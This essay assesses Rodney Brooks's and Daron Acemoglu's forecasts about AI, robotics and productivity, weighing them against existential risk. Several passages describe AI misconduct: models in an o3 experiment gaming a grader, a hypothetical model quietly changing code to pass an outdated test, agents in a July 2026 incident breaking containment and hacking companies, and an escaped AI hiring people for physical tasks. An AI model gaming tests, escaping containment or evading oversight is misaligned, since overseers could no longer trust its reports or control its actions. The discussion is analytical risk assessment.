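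One reader told Brooks that similar reasoning could dismiss global warming. Brooks answered that there had long been data for global warming, but there was no evidence at all that superintelligent machines were possible. That reply was reasonable in 2017 but is weaker now that AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and experimenters have caught models breaking promises to please a grader. Both results are the kind of evidence about the premises that Brooks said did not exist, though neither shows that superintelligence is coming. The dismissal remains popular. The machine-learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan called superintelligence "a science-fiction term" in an October interview, *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026). Calling an idea science fiction or magic describes where people encountered it but doesn't settle whether it is true.

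### The grumpy machines come first

Brooks thinks that people who fear superintelligence imagine the future as some films do, by adding one astonishing machine to the present and changing nothing else. In *Blade Runner*, a detective uses a coin-operated pay phone to call a robot who is almost indistinguishable from a human. In *Bicentennial Man*, a humanoid robot serves breakfast to a man reading a printed newspaper.

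Brooks argues that the world would have changed a great deal by the time a superintelligence arrived. Engineers would first have built many weaker systems, some with milder forms of the same faults. Before any machine wanted to get rid of humanity, there would be a less intelligent and merely belligerent one, before that "really grumpy machines", and earlier still some annoying ones. People would adjust the machines and their own surroundings at each stage. When the superintelligence arrived, they would already have long experience of controlling AI and would share the world with many other intelligent systems.

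Of the seven errors, this one does the most damage to Tegmark's argument. Even if superintelligence is possible and nobody today knows how to control it, Brooks's objection gives a reason to expect that people will have learned how by the time they need to. The objection also applies to Tegmark's story about robots that want to demolish Californian houses, since the residents seem to have no AI systems of their own to help them.

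The objection succeeds only if the faults appear while the machines are still weak, people respond, and the remedies keep working as the machines get stronger. The July 2026 hacking incident fits Brooks's account well, because agents that were far from superintelligent misbehaved and people in the industry soon began talking about slowing down.

The o3 experiment fits Brooks's objection badly. People will notice a grumpy machine, but they may not notice one that has learned to please its examiners. The tendency to side with the grader grew stronger during training, and researchers found it only by designing a special test. The objection also doesn't apply to the forecast *AI 2027*, in which the world changes enormously before the disaster and people adapt by trusting the AI. Brooks assumes that experience with weaker machines makes people more careful, but it could make them less careful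 if those machines nearly always behave well.

When a generation of AI lasts a few months, rather than twenty years like a generation of factory equipment, the next one may arrive before people have had time to learn from the last.

### How a forecaster who expects little can make the same errors

In the 2017 essay, Brooks quoted Arthur C. Clarke's rule that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong, and admitted that he should be wary of it. But he also wrote that no program could understand one page of code as well as a student who had taken a month of programming classes. He offered this as a sign that machines were far from writing better AI systems than humans do. Models now write and repair whole programs, so his example no longer supports that claim.

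Sceptics can misuse suitcase words as easily as enthusiasts can. In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks says that LLMs "cannot reason at all", by any reasonable definition of reason. But "reason" was on his own list of words that cover many different abilities. To unpack it, he would have to say which of those abilities the models lack and how to check. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also holds that AI does not think or reason as humans do, but in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) she discusses how to build better measures of machine cognition, which is more useful than a flat denial.

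Brooks warns against confusing performance with competence. People can also make this error in reverse, by inferring general incompetence from one silly mistake. If a person cannot do a simple sum, we doubt that he can do calculus, but today's models can fail at easy tasks and still succeed at harder ones.

In August 2026, a reader of *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* asked Brooks whether technologies were now spreading faster than they used to. Brooks replied that the reader was making the "this time is different" mistake, as people had in all the earlier cases. Those cases make slow change a sensible starting assumption. But Brooks did not say what he would expect to see if this time were different, so his position is as hard to refute as the appeals to magic he complains about.

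### A model that writes the payroll software

Suppose a company's AI model writes a program that calculates wages, and the program passes every test the company has. Brooks would describe passing the tests as performance, and he would ask whether the model has the competence of an engineer who had written the same program.

Asking the model to explain its code will not settle this. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks complains that an LLM gives something that "sounds like an answer", and a fluent explanation could be just that. His 2014 essay suggests better tests. He wrote that a machine which really knew something could say what follows from it, when it applies, and what would happen if it were false.

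The company changes the rule to pay extra only for hours beyond 80 in a fortnight. An employee who works 45 hours one week and 35 the next used to earn five hours of overtime and will now earn none. Before anyone runs the new program, the model has to predict which employees' pay will change. It also has to find every other part of the software that relied on the weekly limit, such as the page that warns managers when somebody is close to it. The company leaves in place one old test that still expects the five hours. A competent engineer would report that the test is out of date, but a model that had only learned to pass tests might change the program to satisfy it without telling anyone.

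The company needs many such tasks, created after the model's training so that its training data cannot include the answers, and a human engineer for comparison. Suppose the model and the engineer each succeed at 95 of 100 routine tasks, and the engineer succeeds at 85 of 100 altered ones. If the model succeeds at only 30 of the altered tasks, Brooks's diagnosis is correct. If it succeeds at 84, it is competent at this kind of programming, even if it works nothing like a human mind. It might still be useless at settling a pay dispute, because a machine can be competent in one field and incompetent in another.

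The theorem-proving models of 2026 have passed part of such a test. Claude could not have remembered a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had found one before. But an expert guided it for months, and Brooks's second law of AI holds that most successful systems have a human somewhere in the loop whose intelligence "smooths the edges". A fuller test would measure how much the results get worse when the expert leaves the model to choose its own approach and notice when it has failed.

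Brooks accepts that coding assistants have made real progress, but he calls coding a narrow field. Coding is narrow in that an excellent programmer may not be able to cook or look after a patient. But AI systems are software, so a machine competent only at programming and research could still speed up the development of its successors.

A machine would need very wide competence to seize and keep control, because people would resist in ways its training had never covered. Software can cause a disaster with much less competence, or none, as Knight Capital's did when it lost $440 million.

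## How Brooks's dated forecasts have fared

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published three tables of forecasts covering self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050, just after his 95th birthday, so that people could hold him to them.

Brooks chose the dates by asking how far each technology had already come. If nobody had demonstrated it in a laboratory, he thought it was a long, long way off. If there were only prototypes, it was still a long way off. If companies already used something similar at scale and only had to improve it, it might arrive before too long. He admitted that even this approach could make him too hopeful. It would have led him to expect everyone to be using IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, by about 2010, but at the end of 2017 IPv6 carried 2 to 20 percent of traffic, depending on the kind.

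### How he keeps score

Brooks labels most forecasts "no earlier than" a given year, "by" a given year, or "not in my lifetime", which means not before 2050. He explained the scoring in his first review, *predictions scorecard* (Brooks, 2019). A forecast of "no earlier than 2019" counts as accurate if the event had not happened by the end of 2018, even if it happens in 2090 or never.

A forecast that something will happen "no earlier than" a given date can fail only by being too pessimistic. Someone who wrote "no earlier than 2045" beside every entry would have a nearly perfect record but would have told readers almost nothing. Only one of the 18 entries in Brooks's table on cars has a latest date as well as an earliest one. Brooks saw the problem, and wrote in 2019 that he might eventually use pale blue to mark forecasts as too optimistic if the events still had not happened years after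 their earliest dates.

The dates Brooks first gave were useful because other people were promising much earlier ones. He keeps a list of 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due to come true by the end of 2025, and by his count none has.

| Forecast from 2018 | Brooks's date | What has happened | His score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere in part of a major US city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo offers this, with remote helpers | "Hemming and hawing" |
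| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | 14 cities by September 2026 | Accurate (called early) |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Demonstration no earlier than 2026, products no earlier than 2030 and 2035 | No demonstration by July 2026 | Products still open |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one kind | Accurate (called early) |
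| A conversational agent with long-term context | Demonstration no earlier than 2023, in use 2025 | Fluent, but with too little memory for Brooks | Too optimistic |
| The "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | No earlier than 2023, by 2027 | LLMs, in 2023 | Accurate |

In July 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), Brooks scored seven forecasts before their dates had arrived. That left 19 open, none due before 2030. He marked the forecast about elderly care as accurate because no robot will be doing the job by 2028. But he wrote that he had been "way too optimistic" about research funding, and that such robots are much further away. He called his 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots "in real danger", although his rules do not count a forecast as wrong if the robot arrives late.

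### Taxis with remote helpers

In January 2025, Brooks added the category "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have arrived early but are not what their makers had promised. Without it, he would have had to mark his forecast about taxis that stop anywhere as about eight years too pessimistic.

Brooks had already written in 2019 that "driverless" meant nobody in the car and nobody "even operating it remotely", so he did not invent the standard to save the forecast. But Waymo's remote staff do not steer the cars. They answer queries from a car, or tell it to turn left when it repeatedly tries to turn right.

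A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how much Waymo's cars can depend on remote staff. The cars can treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and stationary cars blocked junctions.

On an ordinary day the cars need much less help. The news aggregator Ground News puts the number of remote assistance workers at about 70, and InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reports 500,000 paid rides a week, or roughly 7,000 for each worker. Brooks has heard that the cars call for help every few miles. If so, most of the calls must take only seconds. Investors estimating the service's running costs should care about these workers, as Brooks does. But he forecast that passengers would not be able to take such a ride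 until at least 2032, and they already can, so an impartial scorer would probably call the forecast a miss.

Brooks judged his forecast about the 50 cities more strictly. In July he agreed to count services with remote helpers, which made the forecast easier to disprove. Waymo had operated in five cities in 2025, and he expected it to reach ten by the end of 2026. On 1 September it opened in Tampa, San Diego and Denver, bringing its total to 14, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026), although it does not cover all of any city. To prove him wrong, Waymo would have to expand from 14 cities to 50 by the end of 2027. He will almost certainly be right, though by a smaller margin than he expected in July.

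### The forecasts that could fail by being late

Brooks took more of a risk when he predicted that something would happen by a certain date or in a certain year. Three of these forecasts were about opinion. He expected academics, then the technical press, then the popular press to start discussing the limits of deep learning, and he judged himself right each time.

His record on technology is mixed. As he forecast, a private company sent people on a suborbital flight by 2018, an American rocket carried people into orbit by 2021, and the "next big thing" arrived by 2027. But a second American company did not put people into orbit by 2022 (Boeing did in 2024), tourists are not flying to the edge of space every week in 2026, and Brooks does not think anyone had built the conversational agent he forecast by 2025. He had expected too much in all three cases. He once admitted to the opposite mistake,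 when venture capitalists saw through the hype about deep learning sooner than he had predicted.

In January 2026, Brooks judged that his forecasts had "held up pretty well, though overall I was a little too optimistic". That assessment is fair for robots and rockets but less fair for AI software.

### The breakthrough he dated but did not recognise

In 2018, Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023 and would be something researchers had already published papers about. *Attention Is All You Need*, the key paper on the design behind LLMs, had appeared in June 2017, and LLMs became famous in 2023. Brooks asked himself whether he had seen LLMs coming and answered "No and yes". He calls the date lucky and says he had no idea that the breakthrough would be LLMs.

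In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021), Brooks discussed GPT-3, which OpenAI had released the year before. He approved of a comparison with a ouija board, in which people see what they wish to see, and wrote that GPT-3's random rants "will not let it be part of any serious product". He also wrote that he saw no real candidates for the next big thing. A reader asked him to address how such models improved as they grew, and pointed out that GPT-3 could do arithmetic without being specifically trained for it. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it built on a descendant of GPT-3, less than two years after the scorecard.

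Brooks judged well how often breakthroughs come, but dismissed this one when he saw it. His record is therefore better evidence of how long a typical technology takes than of whether a particular technology is typical. He also wrote in 2018 that no general intelligence would suddenly do all sorts of things, and that there would be "point solutions for a long, long time to come". He gave no date for this prediction, so his scores leave it out. An LLM cannot do physical tasks such as folding a shirt, but the same model can now translate a letter, repair a program and help with a proof, which makes it hard to describe as a point solution.

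### Four speeds of change

In his August 2026 essay, Brooks argues that people make bad forecasts because they confuse four processes that run at different speeds.

A new idea usually needs ten to twenty years of research to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Neural networks took much longer, from the first mathematical model of a neuron in 1943 to the image-recognition results of 2012 and then to LLMs. Once an idea works, people rush to exploit it, and a major improvement follows every six months or so. Hype spreads much faster than research advances. In mid-2025 no bus in San Francisco carried an advertisement for AI agents, and a year later nearly every bus did.

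Deployment at scale is also slow. Software typically takes twenty years or more, even though copying it costs nothing. Linux, a free operating system, dates from 1991, and Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. Hardware takes longer. Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987, and in 2026 Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars. Reshaping the economy comes last, and he says it has always taken more than fifty years of continuous use at scale.

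This is a useful corrective for anyone who sees a better model every few months and expects offices to change as quickly, but it is less convincing as a law. The reader who thought the cycles were getting shorter suggested that they now take perhaps ten years, down from twenty to fifty. Brooks accused him of making the "this time is different" mistake and of wanting to be "alive at the golden time when Jesus returns". The second accusation is a guess about the reader's motives and doesn't address his question about the speed of adoption.

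More than a billion people use AI four years after ChatGPT appeared. Brooks measures deployment from a well-engineered product to mass adoption, and by that measure LLMs took about a fifth of the twenty years he estimated. He could correctly reply that asking a chatbot for a recipe is very different from rebuilding a business around it, and economists who expect slow effects make a similar point. But that means he needs separate time estimates for using software and for reorganising work around it.

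### Who writes the code, and who has the job

Programming is the work that AI has changed most, so it is a good test of Brooks's forecasts. In January 2025, he denied that coding jobs were about to disappear but added that people's tasks might shift (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

The tasks have changed a great deal. In 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that AI generated 30 percent of the company's code, according to Mind Matters (2025), which called such claims by chief executives self-serving. In September 2026 Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic added, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported in October. Programmers also use AI to rewrite large programs that they would once have left alone. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines into a different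 programming language in 11 days. GitHub rewrote more than 800,000 lines in three and a half months. The engineer who did most of that work thought a whole team would once have needed a year or two, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026).

None of these figures measures jobs. Suppose AI lets each of a firm's 100 programmers produce five times as much software. The firm still needs all 100 if customers want five times as much, but only 40 if they want twice as much, and AI might write 90 percent of the code in either case. People also still do a lot of the remaining work. At Google DeepMind, about 88 percent of code changes needed a human to steer or contribute, Decrypt reported in October 2026.

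Some evidence suggests harm to beginners. A Stanford study found that employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 percent between 2022 and 2025, according to an MIT Technology Review article excerpted in Slashdot's *Does AI Really Make Coders Faster?* The fall coincided with the spread of AI coding tools, which does not prove that the tools caused it, and the figure excludes older programmers and 2026. Brooks's statement has held so far, because companies still employ people to make software, but it would also hold if the job became very different and much harder to enter.

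For existential risk, where the change happened first matters more than the number of programmers. Brooks's twenty-year estimate fits banks, hospitals and factories, which have old systems and good reasons to be careful. AI companies adopted their own coding tools almost at once and use them to build the next models. For AI to become dangerous by speeding up its own development, only a few companies would need to adopt it quickly, so slow adoption elsewhere would do little to prevent that.

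### Why robots are still clumsy

Brooks has a much stronger case on robot hands. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he criticised companies such as Tesla and Figure, which plan to teach humanoid robots manual skills by training them on videos of people at work. The companies hope to repeat the success of speech recognition, image labelling and LLMs, where systems learned from huge amounts of data.

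Brooks replies that engineers prepared the data carefully in all three cases. Before speech software learns from sound, it normally cuts the signal into frames of about 25 milliseconds and divides it into frequency bands, using techniques that originated in telephone engineering. Engineers could do this because people had spent a century learning to record and transmit sound. They had done the same with pictures, and with writing for much longer. Nobody has a comparable way to record, transmit and replay touch.

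Touch matters because people rely on it heavily. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors of one class, including around 1,000 in each fingertip. In a film from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When her fingertips are numb, she fumbles repeatedly, drops a match, and takes about four times as long.

Brooks also thinks the companies are training their systems to learn the wrong thing. The systems learn which movement to make in response to what the sensors detect at that moment. To light a match, people seem to follow a plan of getting hold of it, turning it and striking it, and use touch to adjust each step. He concludes that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

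The film supports Brooks less than he suggests. The woman did light the match, using her eyes and the feeling left in the rest of her hand, so poor touch slowed her but didn't make the task impossible. His history of LLMs also gives a reason to doubt his argument. Researchers had long expected that a machine would need experience of the physical world to use language well, but LLMs managed without it. Touch could also prove unnecessary. Brooks has a commercial interest too, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why it bothers when humanoids are coming.

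Still, progress in robotics has not proved Brooks wrong. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2025 that the problem was a few years from a solution. Scientific American has since reported that most humanoids are still learning in simulators or from people who control them remotely. In July 2026 Brooks complained that the "homes" in demonstration videos were film sets with wide, clear paths and nobody living there. He has experience with real homes, where one of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks expects the dexterity of robots in actual use to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036.

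### Losing control to a machine without hands

If Brooks is right about robots, an AI that tried to replace humanity would still need people to repair power stations, mine copper and run chip factories. If it killed everyone before robots could do this work, it would soon lose its electricity. Clumsy robots are therefore a real obstacle to Tegmark's scenario of machines that clear land and build more machines, and may delay it by a decade or more. They offer no protection against an AI that causes a catastrophe by mistake or is not trying to survive.

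Loss of control requires much less and could happen entirely in software, through AI copies that nobody can find or a payment system that nobody dares to switch off. An AI that needed human workers would not have to obey them, just as a dictator does not have to obey the people who grow his food.

An AI could hire people to do physical work. When a passenger leaves a Waymo's door open, the car cannot close it, so Waymo pays somebody about $20 through an app called Honk to shut it. Brooks rightly cites these workers as evidence that the taxis are not really autonomous. They also show how easily a system without hands can get a physical job done if it has money and a way to place the order. At present, a company decides what the orders are for, and people can refuse them. But a worker might have no way to tell if a request came from an AI that had escaped its owner.

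One of Brooks's predictions for the decade to 2036 concerns this kind of problem. He expects companies to surround LLMs with "lots of mechanism to keep them boxed in", and says that for most applications nobody has invented the mechanisms yet. He was thinking mainly of false answers and foolish behaviour, but the OpenAI agents that hacked other companies in July 2026 had first broken out of this kind of containment.

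## How large the economic effects of AI will be: Acemoglu's estimate

Brooks argues from the history of technology that AI will take decades to change the economy. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) used arithmetic to reach a similarly modest estimate, that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) in the United States by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. TFP measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Goldman Sachs had predicted that AI would add 1.5 percentage points to annual American productivity growth.

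Acemoglu's figure circulates in slightly different versions. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quotes an early draft that gave 0.71 percent. The published paper also contains a lower estimate of 0.53 percent, which Acemoglu prefers.

### A job as a bundle of tasks

In the economists' task model, a job is a bundle of tasks, and firms assign each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Software could take over entering invoices from a bookkeeper, for example, while the bookkeeper still chases late payers and explains the accounts to the owner. AI can lower the cost of a task by doing it or by helping a worker do it faster, and Acemoglu's estimate covers both.

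To get from single tasks to the whole economy, he used a result called Hulten's theorem:

TFP gain ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

If a firm spends $5 of every $100 on entering invoices, software that cuts that cost by a fifth saves the firm $1, or 1 percent of its total costs. Even if the software made invoice entry free, the firm would save only $5, because it would still pay for everything else.

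The theorem is exact only for small changes. When processing invoices gets slightly cheaper, workers and money move to other uses, but this shift adds so little that economists can ignore it. They could not ignore it if machines took over most work, so the theorem suits a tool that speeds up letter-writing much better than it suits AGI.

### Four numbers multiplied together

Acemoglu began with a study in which researchers asked GPT-4 to judge how much AI could affect 19,265 tasks in American occupations. He counted a task as exposed only if AI could affect more than half of its activities. Weighted by wages, exposed tasks made up 20 percent of the economy.

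A firm will not use AI for a task if setting it up costs more than it saves. Acemoglu estimated that 23 percent of exposed tasks would be worth automating within ten years, a figure he took from a study of computer vision. He applied it to every kind of AI because he had no better figure, and admitted that this was "not an innocuous step". Multiplying 20 percent by 23 percent gives 4.6 percent of the economy.

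Acemoglu estimated the cost saving by averaging the results of two experiments, in which ChatGPT helped office workers finish short writing tasks 40 percent faster and an AI assistant made customer service staff about 14 percent faster. The average is 27 percent, but wages make up only about 53.5 percent of costs in the industries concerned, so the overall saving is 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives the gain of 0.66 percent.

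The first three rows below are Acemoglu's own estimates. The others put different numbers into his formula.

| Assumption | Economy affected | Average cost saving | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Adds an experiment in which programmers worked 56% faster | 4.6% | 19.3% | 0.89% |
| Allows for hard tasks | 4.6% | 11.5% | 0.53% |
| Affected tasks need no labour at all | 4.6% | 53.5% | 2.5% |
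| AI is worth using for every exposed task | 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| Both of the above | 20% | 53.5% | 10.7% |

The share of tasks that AI affects matters most, because a cost saving cannot exceed 100 percent. If AI affects only 4.6 percent of the economy, the formula cannot give more than 4.6 percent, however good the models become. Acemoglu agrees that only a larger share would make a sizable difference. The share is also the least certain part of the calculation, because it depends on the 23 percent figure that he borrowed from another technology.

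*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) leaves out Acemoglu's 23 percent. It multiplies an exposed share of 19.9 percent by a productivity boost of 175.1 percent and a labour share of 57 percent to get a gain of about 20 percent over ten years. But a boost to output is not the same as a cost saving. A worker who produces 175 percent more in an hour needs about 64 percent less time for each piece of work. Using 64 percent in the formula lowers the gain to about 7 percent, and including that 23 percent as well lowers it to 1.7 percent.

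Acemoglu's preferred estimate of 0.53 percent depends on a distinction between tasks that are easy and hard for AI to learn. An easy task has a clear measure of success and a simple link between an action and its result. Boiling an egg is easy, and so is writing a standard piece of code. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is hard, because the answer depends on the patient's history and nobody has a large, reliable record of correct diagnoses. AI must therefore learn by copying doctors, so it will tend to perform like an average one. Acemoglu classed about 27 percent of exposed tasks as hard and assumed that AI would save only 7 percent of their labour costs, a figure he chose by judgement.

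The distinction between easy and hard tasks has held up fairly well. AI has advanced fastest in programming and mathematics, which can be very difficult for people but, like Acemoglu's easy tasks, have a clear measure of success. The estimates of cost savings have held up less well. The office workers in the experiment used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, and the programmers used a tool built on GPT-3. Both were far weaker than the models engineers were using to rewrite large programs by 2026.

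### New products, faster science and better successors

Acemoglu's estimate covers cheaper ways of doing existing work. It leaves out new tasks and products, although he thinks they could bring much larger gains. An electrician with reliable AI advice, for example, might repair advanced equipment that would otherwise need a specialist. He excluded such tasks and products because they are hard to measure, the AI industry was not concentrating on them, and they may require new policies and institutions.

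Some new products would also add to GDP while making people worse off. In one study, students would pay an average of $53 a month to keep using TikTok or Instagram, but would also pay $19 to get everyone in their social network off the platform. Acemoglu inferred that $53 of revenue might come with a $19 net loss to users. He applied that ratio to social media, digital advertising and cyberattacks worth 2 percent of GDP, and found a welfare loss of 0.72 percent. He called this calculation very speculative, and it is useful mainly as an illustration.

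He also left out faster science because he thought large advances of that kind were unlikely within ten years. The proofs of 2026 make that assumption look less safe, though a theorem doesn't add to GDP until someone finds a use for it. Research also has slow steps that greater intelligence does not shorten. If a drug takes two years to design and eight to test, an AI that designs it instantly still leaves eight years of testing. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews economic research on such bottlenecks and describes a recent model in which growth can still become explosive if automation advances fast enough.

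For existential risk, the most important omission from Acemoglu's estimate is AI that improves its successors. He wrote that nobody can completely rule out a "singularity", but that there was no evidence of one so far, and he did not address it further. In his model, a singularity would come from the production of machines, which firms make out of the economy's output and use to produce more. If machines could do enough tasks cheaply enough, each round of production would yield more than it used up, and output would have no limit. Acemoglu assumes that they cannot, so that output stays finite. This is reasonable in a study of office software, but it means that nobody can use the model to find out whether runaway growth will happen.

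### Why other economists expect more

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) estimated AI's effect on productivity growth in two ways. They first compared AI with past technological revolutions and concluded that it should add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year, which would make productivity about 8 to 14 percent higher after a decade than without AI. They then used Acemoglu's formula with their own reading of the evidence on each input, and got a central estimate of about 0.68 points a year, roughly ten times his.

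Unlike Acemoglu's formula, the comparison with past revolutions takes account of new products and reorganised businesses, because their effects are part of the historical record. But it assumes that AI is comparable to those revolutions and will bring economic benefits as quickly.

Several other economists have produced estimates well above Acemoglu's. In *Miracle or Myth?*, the OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief started from his method and concluded that AI could add 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Jonathan Haskel and his co-authors looked instead at investment in software and data. Their central estimate, according to MS2Discovery's notice of a talk by Haskel, is up to 1 percentage point a year of labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe.

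*AI Economics* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated 0.7 to 1.8 points a year from records of what people do with Claude, using the same accounting framework as Acemoglu. Anthropic has an interest in a high number, and its data may overstate the technology's abilities because people tend to bring Claude the tasks it does well. Still, estimates made with the same framework differ by a factor of more than ten, so the result depends heavily on the assumptions. Forecasters must state their assumptions to use the framework, but they can't use it to determine which ones are right.

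Acemoglu's best-known opponent on productivity is Erik Brynjolfsson, whose study of customer service Acemoglu used for one of the two cost savings in his estimate. Brynjolfsson bases his argument on the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity stalls or falls before it rises because firms adopting a major technology first have to reorganise, retrain staff and develop new products. In February 2026, he argued that the United States was entering the "harvest phase", when those efforts raise productivity. According to The Decoder, he put American productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7 percent, nearly double the average of the previous decade. The Decoder noted in its headline that he had co-founded an AI consulting firm.

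Acemoglu also cites the J-curve, but as a reason to think even 0.66 percent may be too high. One study he relies on found that the flat part of the curve lasts at least 20 years for digital technologies. The two economists therefore agree on the shape of the curve but disagree about how far along it the economy is.

### Acemoglu's forecast after two years

In *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, published in July, Acemoglu (2026) still expected AI to replace less than 5 percent of the work people do within ten years. Simple office and cognitive tasks make up about 20 percent of the economy's work, and he thought firms would automate only about a quarter of them in that time. He expected GDP to rise by about 1.5 percent as a result. He admitted that models had improved much faster than he and many others had expected, but he had seen few applications that businesses could easily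 adopt and that would transform how they work.

Acemoglu's 2024 figure of 4.6 percent included both tasks that AI would take over and tasks in which it would only help a worker. His 2026 figure of 5 percent refers to work that AI would replace, so AI could change far more than 5 percent of people's work without proving him wrong.

He explained his caution with a story about speech recognition. In 1997 he developed repetitive strain injuries in both arms and started using Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program that was nearly 95 percent accurate. He expected it to improve quickly as computers got faster. But the company that bought Dragon went bankrupt within months, and a later owner focused on hospitals and businesses. In his view, speech recognition on personal computers is only slightly better now than in 2000. Even a 1 percent error rate can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so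 a user has to check every email.

The story shows that a good invention can fail to reach customers, and that correcting the last few errors can take up much of the time saved. It is a weaker guide to how fast AI will spread, because Dragon had exceptionally unlucky owners and ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch.

The evidence on businesses gives Acemoglu more support. In August he told Lichtenberg that employment in manufacturing and customer service had barely changed, which fits the weak adoption he saw outside coding. Employment is an imperfect guide, because a call centre could keep all its staff and answer more calls. But *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) also found that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all, although adoption was growing fast. These Federal Reserve economists,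 who did most of their analysis in June, judged that AI had so far had only a small effect on national productivity, but that large and lasting effects were likely.

### What the productivity figures can show

The official statistics seem at first to favor Brynjolfsson. American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the preliminary figure in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), dated 8 December, raised this to 4.9 percent, the highest since 2020. Growth over the whole year was lower, at 2.4 percent.

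That 1.3-point revision is about twenty times the yearly effect that Acemoglu predicted. If he is right, AI's contribution will be too small to detect in a quarterly figure. Output per hour also rises when firms give each worker more equipment, even if TFP stays the same.

The timing is a bigger problem for the claim that AI caused the recent productivity growth. Output per hour has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle, but the faster growth began three years before ChatGPT appeared. Carollo and colleagues think the recent improvement probably reflects causes older than generative AI. The recent rate is also not unusual by historical standards. EIG points out that growth was nearly 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2004.

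Brynjolfsson has bet the economist Robert Gordon that productivity growth will average more than 1.8 percent a year from 2020 to 2029, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, an article by one of Brynjolfsson's co-founders. Given the figures so far, he would lose only if growth fell to roughly 0.8 percent a year for the rest of the decade. But he could win because of whatever raised productivity before ChatGPT, so winning would not show that Acemoglu had underestimated AI's economic effects.

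Jason Furman's estimates are easy to confuse with Acemoglu's because the numbers are similar. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to simulate the economy without the boom in data centres. He found that building data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026, or about 0.6 percent including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. Spending on data centres was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but most of it went on imported equipment, which does not count towards American GDP.

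Furman's 0.6 percent is the effect of spending on AI, whereas Acemoglu estimated the effect of using it. Building a data centre adds to spending even if nobody ever finds a use for it. So Furman's figure does not mean that the economy has already received almost all of the ten-year gain Acemoglu forecast. Furman left productivity out of his simulation. He believes that AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

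By late 2026, the figures were consistent with Acemoglu's forecast, but also with a much larger effect that had not yet arrived. They are evidence against the prediction that AI would transform the whole economy within four years of ChatGPT's release.

### A small gain and a large danger

Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 1 percent to productivity in ten years assumes that nothing like superintelligence will arrive in that time. The estimate therefore doesn't show that it is absurd to fear AI will end humanity. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, that enormous productivity gains from automation would require "something close to AGI". He doubts that AGI is near because current models fail at too much real work, especially where human judgement matters most. Since these doubts are one reason his estimate is small, the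 estimate is not additional evidence that AGI is far away.

The formula also weights each task by what people pay for it, which has little to do with how dangerous it would be for a machine to do it. Suppose, for illustration, that the people who develop AI models are paid 0.1 percent of GDP, and that AI halves the cost of their work. The formula gives a TFP gain of 0.05 percent, which is too small to notice, even though this is the work that would produce a superintelligence. The formula also gives little weight to attacking computer networks and designing viruses, because they are tiny parts of the economy.

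AI's limited use outside coding suggests that the models still lack important abilities, since firms would have every reason to use AI widely if it could already do most of what people can do. How much this should change someone's mind depends on how surprising such limited use would be if superintelligence were near. For example, a person might give superintelligence a 20 percent chance of arriving within ten years. She might also think that productivity effects as small as today's would be 90 percent likely if it were not coming and 60 percent likely if it were, since businesses are slow to change in either case. After seeing the figures, she should lower her estimate to about 14 percent, which is a real change but would hardly justify ignoring the danger.

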